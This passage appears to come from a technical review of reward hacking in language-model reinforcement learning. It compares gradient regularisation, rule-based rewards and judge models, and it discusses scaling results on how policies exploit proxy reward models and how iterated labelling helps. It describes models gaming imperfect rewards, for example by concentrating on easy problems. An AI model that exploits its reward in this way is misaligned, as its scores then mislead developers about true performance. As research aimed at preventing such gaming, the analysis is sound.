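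Gradient regularisation was best in all four columns, but its gain with the rule-based reward may not come from preventing reward hacking. On harder mathematics problems with that reward, accuracy reached 57.6% with regularisation, against 54.8% without. After step 250 of the unregularised run, accuracy rose slightly on the easiest fifth of the problems and fell on the others. The paper treats this as a kind of reward hacking, in which the model concentrates on easy problems. But the rule mostly rewards what the test measures, so overfitting or unstable training would explain the decline at least as well.

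These runs made one update per batch, so they provide no evidence about clipping. The DPPO and CFPO experiments with learned reward models, described earlier, compare limits on the update, but not at equal proxy reward or equal divergence. They therefore can't separate the loss function's effect on true reward from the effect of faster or slower training.

### When the reward has to change

On GSM8K, replacing the judge with the rule improved true accuracy more than any change to the objective. Gradient regularisation raised the 1.5B model's accuracy under the judge from 1.9% to 67.8%, but the rule gave 72.9% without a penalty. For the 0.5B model, the best result with the judge was 41.0%, compared with 52.1% for the rule alone. An objective can keep training away from a reward's errors, but it does not identify which answers the judge misgraded.

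New information has to come from better labels, more labels, or a reward model that generalises better from them. In the OpenAI experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve it. A larger policy did not change the proxy's weaknesses either. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence.

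Developers can also collect new labels during training, on responses from the current policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimate the benefit by assuming that each new reward model starts a fresh copy of the same curve, and that the distances d add up. With k rounds of equal length, the final score is

R = k × (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)) = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

The peak is then k times as high and k times as far from the starting model, so a policy could safely reach k² times the KL divergence. The researchers say the assumptions can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds. Each round also needs new comparisons, and these can't correct a systematic mistake by the people or model providing them. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could exploit even the larger reward model they used as the truth, so they left out the comparison with a policy trained directly on it.
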